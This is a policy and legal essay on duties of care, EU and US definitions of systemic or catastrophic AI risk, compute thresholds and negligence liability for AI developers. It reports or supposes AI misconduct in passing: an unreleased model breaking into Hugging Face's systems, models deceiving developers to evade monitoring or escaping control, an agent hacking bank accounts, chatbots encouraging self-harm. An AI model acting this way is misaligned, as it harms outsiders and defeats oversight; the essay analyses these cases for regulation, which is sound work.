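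In 2014, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, added management rules called "heightened standards" for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Staff who make loans or trade are responsible for the risks they take, a separate risk department checks them, and internal auditors check both. The board must approve a written statement of how much risk the bank will accept, and at least two directors must be independent of management.

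The OCC can act on weak controls before a bank fails. In 2020 it fined Citibank $400 million for long-standing failures in risk management, although the bank was solvent.

US regulators have since begun to loosen these duties. In October 2025 the OCC proposed abolishing its recovery-planning guidelines. In November the regulators finalized a cut to an additional capital requirement for the largest banks, because they thought it discouraged banks from trading in safe government bonds. In December the OCC proposed raising the threshold for heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion in assets, arguing that the standards were too burdensome for smaller banks. This would leave about eight banks covered instead of 38. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, would have been far below the new threshold.

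### From workplace safety to online safety

In 2018 the law professor Lorna Woods and the former civil servant William Perrin proposed a statutory duty of care for social media companies in Britain. They modelled it on the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and compared a platform to a public place whose owner has to keep visitors reasonably safe. A regulator would enforce the duty by examining how a company designed and ran its service, not by ruling on individual posts. Under the common law, courts are reluctant to hold anyone liable for failing to stop a third party from doing harm, and on social media the third parties are the users who write the posts. A statutory duty would overcome this obstacle.

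The government adopted the idea of a single duty in 2019, but the Online Safety Act 2023 contains many narrower ones. Companies must, among other things, assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, protect children from some kinds of legal content, and consider users' privacy and freedom of expression. A general duty is harder to apply to speech than to factory safety, because people disagree about which speech is harmful and much harmful speech is legal. Ministers wanted companies to know what the law required, and critics feared that a vague duty would lead platforms to delete anything controversial. In 2022 the government also dropped its plan for duties about legal content that might harm adults.

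The narrower duties left gaps. As passed in 2023, the Act covered AI chatbots only in some cases, such as when users could share the results with each other on the same service or when the chatbot searched the web. A chatbot that only talked to one person at a time could fall outside the Act, even if its advice was dangerous. Carnegie UK, the charity that had published Woods and Perrin's work, had argued for restoring a general duty to the bill.

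Ofcom, the communications regulator, also publishes codes of practice. A company that takes the measures in a code is treated as having met the corresponding duty. This kind of protection from liability, given to a party that meets stated conditions, is called a safe harbour. It gives companies certainty but little legal reason to deal with dangers the code omits, so Ofcom has to keep the codes up to date. In November 2026 it strengthened the measures against child sexual abuse material (Ofcom, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

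#### What has Ofcom achieved?

The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025, and most of the duties to protect children followed that July. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. By October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines on 11 companies, worth over £7 million in total. Only two companies had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. These figures come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's director of online safety to a House of Lords committee.

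Most of the companies were small and based abroad, and some had organized themselves to avoid enforcement, for example by registering in countries that publish little about company ownership. Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a service's income or block it in the UK, but an unpaid fine alone is not sufficient grounds. Griffiths suggested that Parliament might change this and also let Ofcom order urgent temporary measures without first going to court.

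A company that doesn't pay a fine may still improve its behaviour. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for not checking users' ages and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site introduced age checks. It is too early to say whether the Act has changed the largest platforms, which usually have assets in Britain that Ofcom could seize. In October Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Meta had properly assessed the risks of a new feature, Instagram Instants, before launching it. If Meta did not do so properly, it could be in breach even if nobody can trace an injury to the feature.

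### The EU's undefined systemic risks

The EU's Digital Services Act has special rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks" every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks must come from the design, operation or use of the service. Article 34 lists four groups:

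- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to public debate, elections or public security
- harm to public health, children or people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence

Article 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce systemic risks. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining systemic risk*, writes that this moves attention from individual posts to the systems that distribute them. But the Act never defines the term "systemic risk".

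The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025, it issued its first fine, €120 million against the social network X for breaching transparency rules, as Pingen (2026) explained in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. Its first fine over systemic risks came in May 2026, when it fined the Chinese online marketplace Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment.

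Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about online shopping. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products and did not properly consider whether its own recommendations promoted them. The Commission paid an independent organization to buy products from the site. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or parts that could choke a child. In October the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct the assessment. The plan includes a study of the site's recommendations and better measures of whether precautions work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

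The Commission fined another marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million in July for failing to assess or reduce the risks. Stan (2026) reported in *AliExpress fine* that the company judged its moderation by a single flattering statistic, while its own tests showed that counterfeit clothes and unsafe toys stayed on sale for weeks after someone flagged them. AliExpress also did not enforce its policy of penalizing dishonest sellers.

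In these cases the Commission could check the company's account of its own risks by buying a sample of products and counting the dangerous ones, but regulators could not check an estimate of a very rare disaster in the same way.

#### How far does the term stretch?

The Commission seems to apply "systemic" to any serious harm that a platform's design spreads widely. This differs from the word's meaning in banking, since an unsafe charger can start a fire in one home without endangering the whole market.

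In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scrolling and other addictive features broke the Act. If ByteDance, TikTok's owner, earned the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Act's open wording lets the Commission deal with features that lawmakers did not foresee, but companies may learn what it covers only when the Commission accuses them of a breach. There is also political resistance, and the fine on X risked reviving a dispute with Washington over free speech, according to a report in Fortune (2025).

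The missing definition also makes audits harder. Each platform must pay for an independent audit every year, but the auditor has no official measure of how much risk is too much. In the first reports, published in late 2024, auditors often relied on benchmarks the companies had supplied.

A company that regularly reports on its risks may still fail to act on them. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Facebook and Instagram had shown users millions of scam advertisements. Meta had identified this risk in its reports, but the risk remained largely unchanged across four of them. Meta can still contest the finding. In an earlier preliminary finding, about children under 13, the Commission called one of Meta's assessments "incomplete and arbitrary". Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half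 of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for a campaign group, takes this to mean that companies must consider outside research as well as their own judgment.

### Children, chatbots and free speech

Some members of Congress want a duty of care to protect children on social media and chatbots. The Senate passed one version of the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. The current Senate version would require platforms to prevent and reduce harm to minors, and Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would create a duty of care for chatbots, according to *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026). *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group where Nonnecke works, also proposes making companies test their chatbots for risks to children and publish the results. Civil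 liberties groups object that platforms afraid of liability would remove lawful material, such as advice for gay teenagers or discussion of suicide, and that the First Amendment forbids the government from pressuring them to do so. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful content, because it probably violated the First Amendment. Supporters reply that a duty can cover design features, such as endless scrolling and late-night notifications, without judging what anyone says. This argument works best for features that operate the same way whatever the content. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that encourages a child to hurt herself, because the danger comes from what the chatbot says.

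## What counts as a systemic risk from AI?

The EU left "systemic risk" undefined in its law on online platforms, but two years later it defined the term for AI, based on what a model can do. American lawmakers instead list a few kinds of disaster and set thresholds for casualties and financial damage. The definition determines which companies owe extra duties and whether a danger counts before it has hurt anyone.

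### The EU definition, clause by clause

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

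The Act defines a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A very unlikely disaster can therefore count if it would be severe enough, but the Act sets no figure for probability or severity.

A general-purpose model can competently do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The models behind chatbots are the usual example. A program that could only design viruses would probably fall outside the definition, however dangerous it was.

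High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models can do. The standard therefore rises as the field advances. A model that led the field in 2024 may no longer meet it, even though it is still just as useful to a criminal. This is partly reasonable, because once many models can do something dangerous, one more adds little to the danger.

The words "specific to" exclude harms that much less capable models could also cause. If only the best models can find unknown flaws in hospital software, the risk of attacks that exploit those flaws is specific to their capabilities. The risk of spam is not, since much weaker models can write it. Not all of the Act's examples meet this test. They appear in a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law that helps courts interpret the law but does not bind them. The European Commission's *Recital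 110* page lists major accidents, models that copy themselves and help with making weapons, but it also lists discriminatory content, which weak models produce too.

Reach matters because a popular model can make the same mistake in many places at once. If half of Europe's hospitals used one model to check prescriptions, a single error in the model could harm patients across the continent. The recital also mentions an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "an entire city", which is the closest the Act comes to the meaning of systemic risk in banking.

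The value chain runs from the developer, through the companies that build products on its model, to the people who use them. A flaw in the model can spread along this chain into thousands of products. The value-chain wording fits theft less well, because if criminals stole a model and used it to attack a power station, the harm would not spread through the developer's customers. The drafters probably meant to cover such cases, since the recital says that systemic risks can arise at any stage of a model's life and depend partly on its security.

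### How the EU classifies a model

A regulator can't easily apply that definition to each new model, so the Act uses a shortcut. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page (text as amended up to 27 July 2026), a model counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations, which are simple calculations such as multiplying two numbers.

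Engineers often estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, then multiplying the result by 6. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the presumption would apply.

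The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. It can argue at the same time that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, even though it meets the test. It has to substantiate this, much as a British employer has to prove that a further precaution was not reasonably practicable. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

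The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* page reproduces, lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training, or its cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
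- test results, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access
- the number of registered end users

The annex does not assign weights to its criteria, so a developer cannot calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. The Dodd-Frank Act's ten factors for insurers had the same drawback. The developer of a designated model can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models it has classified as posing systemic risk.

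#### High risk and systemic risk

The Act also classes some AI systems as "high-risk" based on what people use them for. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it planned to regulate uses, not the underlying models. In Tech Policy Press's example, software that screens job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter would not. This approach worked poorly for models that thousands of different products could share. The final law therefore regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

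One product can fall under both the high-risk and the systemic-risk rules. A recruitment tool built on a frontier model is a high-risk system because of its purpose, while the model's developer has duties about systemic risk even if no customer uses the model for anything sensitive. Kierans and colleagues add that a model could become dangerous during training, before anyone uses it, for instance by developing the ability to deceive its developer.

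#### An ageing threshold

The threshold dates from 2023, when very few models had reached it. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note in which the Commission prioritised reviewing the threshold that year and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that by April experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

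The EU amended the AI Act that summer and left the threshold at 10²⁵. The European Commission can change it without another amendment, because the Act requires the Commission to adjust the figure when necessary to keep up with the technology. The Commission has said it could change the number or add further thresholds, and that it intends to clarify how it will classify models.

### The four risks in the Code of Practice

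Classifying a model doesn't tell its developer what to look for. The Act leaves most of that to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every developer who signs it must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm:** the model makes it much easier to cause an attack or accident with such materials, or makes the result much worse.
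- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on power or water supplies.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks. They start by listing possible harms to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then check whether each one meets the legal definition, which requires that it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain. The code suggests further signs of systemic risk, such as harm that happens very fast, sets off other harms or is hard to reverse.

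Suppose a developer is deciding whether to count users' emotional dependence on its model as a systemic risk. Millions of people might use the model, and the effect on public health could be serious. But much simpler chatbots can also make people dependent, so the developer could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. A critic could reply that a more capable model is more persuasive and better company. The code leaves the first decision to the developer.

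### The American list of disasters

Most American laws and bills avoid this kind of judgment by naming outcomes. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the state versions. The main federal proposal, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), was still before a House committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic also gave lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model if it imminently threatened a disaster of the listed size, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

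| Law or proposal | Term used | Casualties | Dollars | Compute or revenue test | Risks named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Over 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million, with lower limits for fine-tuned models | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, crimes by a model with little human oversight, other grave harm to public safety |
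| California SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion | Over 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties are for "large frontier developers", with over $500 million in annual revenue | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight, loss of control |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, as amended) | Catastrophic risk | As in SB 53 | Over $1 billion | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | As in SB 53 |
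| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Catastrophic risk | As in SB 53 | Over $1 billion | Large frontier developers | As in SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, 2026) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and again above $5 billion and $10 billion | As in SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons |
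| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion | Frontier models, with no figure reported | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |

The wording around the numbers also affects which risks count. Under the FRONTIER Act, the harm must come from a single incident, and the model must "materially contribute" to it. The bill excludes information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form. But the other source must not be a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), so a developer cannot rely on this exclusion just because a rival's model gives the same answer.

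The American definitions cover fewer models and fewer harms than the EU's. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Developers rarely publish how many operations they use, so the true numbers of models may be higher. No American law in the table covers large-scale manipulation or violations of fundamental rights.

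### What training compute misses

A developer can calculate training compute before building a model, and using it as a measure doesn't require agreement on what makes a model dangerous. Compute was also a reasonable guide to ability while developers improved models mainly by making them bigger. Much of the improvement now comes from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned the model a high score on practice tasks, and from letting a model compute for longer during inference, when it works on an answer.

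DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, showed that a developer could build a highly capable model with less computing power. By DeepSeek's own figures, its base model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for that training, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn the base model into one of the best reasoning models of its time.

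Governor Gavin Newsom of California made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the expensive ones the bill covered. New York's legislators first tried to cover cheap models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. The final law dropped that rule, which, as CSIS observes, would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways.

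Lawmakers can partly fix this by counting more of the training compute. The EU figure includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data, and the FRONTIER Act counts reinforcement learning, but neither counts inference. If a customer runs 10,000 copies of a model on one problem for a week, the copies together may achieve something no single copy could, but the model's training compute stays the same.

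The threshold also catches models that are no longer remarkable, as the many models approaching 10²⁵ show. The best defence of compute is that it works as a first filter, provided that someone can correct it when it wrongly includes or misses a model. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold and designate a smaller model. The official in charge of the FRONTIER Act could only raise the threshold. If training became ten times more efficient, models as capable as those at today's threshold would need a tenth of the compute, and Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general propose rules for smaller developers to the legislature, but lawmakers removed that provision.

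### Small harms that add up

Suppose 100 million people ask a model for medical advice, and its mistakes raise each person's chance of dying that year by one in a million. About 100 more people would die, twice the threshold in the American laws. But those laws would not count this as a catastrophic risk, because the people would die in different hospitals and for different reasons rather than in a single incident. Few of the families could prove that the model was to blame.

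The EU definition covers effects on public health and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. But the developer could object that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because a weaker model would have made more mistakes.

Supporters of the narrow definition can answer that harms of this kind leave evidence. Researchers can compare patients who used the model with patients who did not, and regulators can respond while the harm is still growing. Regulators would have no such chance with an engineered epidemic, which is a good reason to reserve the most demanding duties for sudden disasters. This argument is weaker for harms that are hard to measure, such as a gradual loss of trust in elections.

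### Several models at once

Suppose that thousands of investment firms use trading software built on three developers' models. The models have learned from similar data, so they all react to a piece of bad news by selling at once. Each model would have been harmless if the others had behaved differently. A banker would recognize this as a systemic risk because it resembles a crisis among banks that own the same bonds.

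The American definitions would almost certainly not cover it. Selling shares is neither a cyberattack nor a crime, no model has escaped anyone's control, and the FRONTIER Act excludes a fall in the value of equity from damage to property. The EU recital at least mentions interactions and chain reactions, but the EU Act classifies one model at a time.

The phrase "materially contribute" works better when an attacker uses one company's model to find a flaw in a bank's software and another company's model to write the code that exploits it. Both models may have contributed materially, and neither developer can escape responsibility by blaming the other. For the trading crash, giving someone responsibility for the whole system is more promising. Bank regulators score connections between banks as well as the banks themselves. An AI regulator could similarly find out how many hospitals, banks and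 power companies depend on each model. The count of business users in Annex XIII is a crude first step toward this.

### Danger before release

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI reported that a research model it had never released played the largest confirmed role. The incident showed that a model can harm outsiders before it has any customers.

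The EU definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for "research, development or prototyping" before putting them on the market. Read literally, the definition leaves out the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Andrš argues that companies still cannot assume their in-house models are exempt. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four readings of the Act that would cover these models and the main objections, including the Act's exception for scientific research. One possible argument is that the Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use in the Union". That could cover an internal system that staff use in Paris, but perhaps not one that only staff in San Francisco use.

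In the United States, the FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both define catastrophic risk to include a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. The FRONTIER Act also defines a "critical safety incident" to include the theft of a model's parameters, loss of control over the model, and some cases in which it deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one is injured. Companies might worry that ordinary research would require many reports, since experimental models often misbehave. The bill partly addresses this concern by excluding deception in tests designed to provoke it.

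### Probability without accidents

The American laws cover only a risk that is "foreseeable and material", but no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe that could be used to estimate the odds. Suppose tests show that a new model raises a determined amateur's chance of making a biological weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If one such person tries each year, the model adds about a 1 in 1,100 chance of an attack that year. If a hundred people try, it adds about 9 percentage points. The developer can measure how much its model helps an amateur but has no good way to count the people who would try.

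Kierans and colleagues concede that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than that of a nuclear accident. They answer that researchers have become better at cataloguing the ways AI could cause harm, so developers can work through particular scenarios. Working through scenarios helps developers choose precautions, but it doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

A more complete answer is to leave probability out when deciding which developers have the duty. The Basel Committee does this with banks when it scores how much damage a failure would cause, and the EU does something similar when it classifies AI models by capability. Regulators still have to be open about leaving probability out. The Financial Stability Oversight Council lost to MetLife in court partly because its guidance had promised to consider how vulnerable a company was, and it had not done so. The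 EU could face a similar challenge because its definition of risk includes probability, and a developer might try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the feared harm is very unlikely.

### Why 50 deaths?

Any fixed threshold invites the objection that it treats smaller disasters as acceptable. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that causing $999 million of damage and killing 49 people "isn't really a problem" under Anthropic's draft.

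When a law applies before an accident, a threshold of 50 deaths is only a rough guide to how large a disaster developers should guard against, because nobody can predict that a model will kill 49 people and not 51. The threshold doesn't make smaller harms lawful. If a model kills one person, negligence law still applies unless the legislature has displaced it. The EU counts a single death caused by an AI system as a "serious incident", but it uses that term for incidents that companies may have to report, not to decide which models pose systemic risk.

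A better criticism is that the American laws set no probability threshold. British safety regulators also used 50 deaths to define an intolerable accident, but they set a limit on its probability of 1 in 5,000 a year. Two reasonable people could agree that a model might cause 50 deaths and still disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance is "material" under the American laws.

### Duties beforehand and claims afterwards

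The EU's approach is better suited to a duty to act before an accident. A developer can measure its training compute and test its model's abilities without waiting for a disaster or estimating how likely one is. But "society as a whole" is too vague a basis for punishing a company that failed to foresee some unusual harm, so the four risks in the code will probably matter more in practice. The American lists also give developers something definite to test for. A good law could use capability to decide which models it covers, and a list of disasters to decide what their developers must look for first, including before release.

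A claim for damages does not depend on either definition, because the injured person has to prove her own loss and its cause, and a court can count deaths that have already happened without forecasting any. An official classification might help her show that the harm was foreseeable. The American phrase "materially contribute" could be more useful if a legislature wrote it into the rules on compensation, because AI accidents may have several causes.

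A minimum number of casualties would be a poor condition for suing, because someone with a broken spine has the same injury whether the accident hurt 40 people or 60. People living near Three Mile Island similarly lost the benefit of strict liability because regulators did not class the accident as severe enough. A high casualty threshold makes more sense as the trigger for measures needed only after a large disaster, such as a compensation fund that the whole industry pays into.

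## What duty do AI developers already owe under negligence law?

American AI developers already owe reasonable care to anyone whose body or property their models foreseeably put at risk. Negligence law covers a risky activity unless a court or statute excludes it, so this duty required no new legislation. Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Courts have not yet settled how much care developers must take, and an injured person may struggle to prove that a developer took too little.

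### How the ordinary duty applies to a model

Van der Merwe and colleagues give three examples of developers who could plausibly be liable today if they were careless:

- Researchers ask a new model to write a computer worm, to see whether it can. The worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines.
- A user tells a released model to make money. It hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended.
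- A developer releases a model without checking how criminals might use it. A criminal uses it to write a destructive worm that he could not have written alone.

The bank example is the hardest for the victims, because stolen money may count as pure economic loss.

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that the law would hold hobbyists and paid experts to the same standard, that of a reasonably careful AI modeller. Not knowing a common technique would be no excuse, but developers would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that practitioners have not yet accepted. This limit matters for frontier AI because many of the most promising safety methods are recent research.

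Defendants in negligence cases rarely dispute that they owed a duty. A developer might still argue that it owed none if its free model injured a distant stranger, and Choi thinks some courts would agree. Developers may also invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what their users post, but it probably doesn't cover text the model writes itself.

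An English court would probably find a duty of care if the developer's own acts caused physical injury, as the police officers' acts did in *Robinson*, but would hesitate more if a criminal had misused the model.

### Where product liability may not reach

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness. That would help many injured users, but a court must first accept that a model is a product. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Even if software is a product, these rules mainly apply to products that companies sell or distribute commercially, so they may not cover several of the ways a frontier model could hurt people.

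| Situation | Why product liability may not apply | What a negligence court would consider |
|---|---|---|
| A developer uses an unreleased model for its own research, and the model attacks an outside network | The developer has not sold or distributed it | How well the developer contained and monitored it |
| Thieves copy a model's weights (its parameters) and use them in an attack | The developer did not supply the model to the thieves | How well the developer protected the weights |
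| A developer lets anyone download the weights free of charge | There may be no commercial sale | Whether the developer tested for dangerous abilities first |
| A developer gives a powerful model to a customer it had reason to distrust | The model works as designed, so it has no defect | Whether the developer checked the customer |

OpenAI's unreleased model, which broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, fits the first row. OpenAI did not discover the intrusion until days later, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups filed against five AI developers. In a negligence case, a jury could consider whether reasonable monitoring would have caught it sooner.

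Ramakrishnan also worries that product liability focuses too much on the finished product and on what its buyers expect. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. A careful developer might give it to hospitals and power companies first, so that they can fix their systems before criminals get access. The model is the same whether or not the developer takes this precaution, and its customers may be happy with it either way. Under negligence law, a court can consider how the developer released the model and the danger to people who never used it.

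### Two proposed reforms

#### A duty to prevent human-like wrongs

Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. She could have sued for fraud if a human salesperson had done this, but she cannot sue the model, because it is not a legal person. She probably cannot sue the developer in negligence either, because she lost only money. A child may face the same problem if a chatbot draws them into sexual conversations that cause severe distress but no physical injury. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem".

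The proposed solution is for courts to widen the duty of care so that developers must take reasonable care not to release an agent that does things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. (An intentional tort is a deliberate civil wrong, such as fraud or assault.) The customer would still have to prove that the developer had been careless. Developers would therefore be liable in fewer cases than if the model were treated as their employee, because employers must pay for an employee's wrongs even if they hired and supervised that employee carefully.

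The reform covers only conduct that is already unlawful for humans, which partly addresses judges' fear of unlimited claims for economic loss. A model that gave poor investment advice would not normally trigger the duty, but one that invented a fake fund might. However, fraud usually requires the speaker to know that a statement is false, so judges would have to decide what it means for a model to know something, or drop the requirement and risk treating honest mistakes as fraud. Ramakrishnan's alternative test, whether the model violated people's clear expectations of safety, avoids the question of knowledge but is vaguer.

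#### A malfunction doctrine

The other reform concerns proof of breach. Suppose a chatbot encourages a child to kill himself, or assures a deluded man that his mother is plotting against him and he then kills her. The family may have the conversation but not the developer's test results. Ramakrishnan expects such families could usually get enough evidence eventually. But the cost and uncertainty of getting it reduce the settlement they can get, and may stop them from suing.

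Under the proposed "behavioral malfunction doctrine", a plaintiff who proved that the model had clearly malfunctioned could take the question of breach to a jury. The jury would be allowed, but not required, to find the developer careless without hearing from an expert. Courts already allow a similar inference when, for example, a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken care, as British employers must under the 1974 Act.

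Judges could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it, that violates society's clear safety expectations, or that contradicts the developer's own intentions for the model. They could also leave the term undefined at first, as American courts did with product defects. Ordinary errors would not count, so a medical chatbot would malfunction if it invented a plainly false fact, but not if it suggested a plausible diagnosis that turned out to be wrong.

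A barrel seldom falls out of a warehouse window unless someone was careless, but a model may occasionally misbehave despite its developer's best efforts. If a careful developer reduced the rate of serious malfunctions to one in 100 million conversations, and users held a billion conversations a day, the model would still malfunction ten times a day. A lawsuit over any malfunction that caused an injury could go to a jury. The developer could defend itself with records of its testing, which would give it a good reason to keep them. But if juries usually treated the malfunction itself as proof of carelessness, developers would face something close to strict liability.

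### Do voluntary standards set the duty?

Even with a malfunction doctrine, a jury would need some idea of what a careful developer does. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already describe much of this, especially the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. A 2024 supplement suggests that developers make "a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Citing a 2024 review of company policies, Kierans and colleagues conclude that many developers seemed to lack such a plan and were already breaching their duty of care. They cite *The T.J. Hooper* to show that a failure to take precautions can be negligent even if it is common in the industry.

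Kierans and colleagues are right that a voluntary standard can be strong evidence in court, but it is not law, and a jury could still decide that a reasonable developer did not need to follow a particular suggestion. NIST lets organizations apply its AI Risk Management Framework to suit their needs and resources. Kierans and colleagues write that the companies committed to following NIST's standards, but the 2023 White House commitment they quote is weaker. It concerns sharing safety information and mentions the framework as one example of a forum for doing so. *The T.J. Hooper* does not make the framework binding either, because Judge Hand left the final decision about reasonable care to the courts.

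A developer without a plan to halt development would also not be liable for every later accident, because the claimant must prove that the lack of a plan caused the harm. If thieves copied a model using an employee's password, such a plan would probably have made no difference.

Choi's more basic objection is that the framework is too vague to settle many disputes. It lists broad values such as safety, fairness and privacy, but leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment". NIST acknowledges that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure AI risks. A specific suggestion, such as having a plan to halt development, is therefore more useful to a jury than the framework's general principles.

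Because experts disagree so much, Choi suggests courts might judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by the accepted customs of their profession. Developers could then choose between respectable approaches, and courts could still punish obviously unacceptable ones. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so this rule could let them set their own standard. If they all released models after a week of testing, a claimant would find it hard to argue that a week was too short.

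### Obstacles for claimants

#### Misuse by somebody else

A developer whose model helped a criminal will argue that the criminal caused the harm. Lawyers call the criminal's act an intervening cause. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that modern American courts tend to accept this defence only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Users who trick models into ignoring their safeguards are a familiar problem, so a developer would struggle to show that such misuse was unforeseeable. The developer has a better defence if someone else retrained the model and substantially changed its behaviour.

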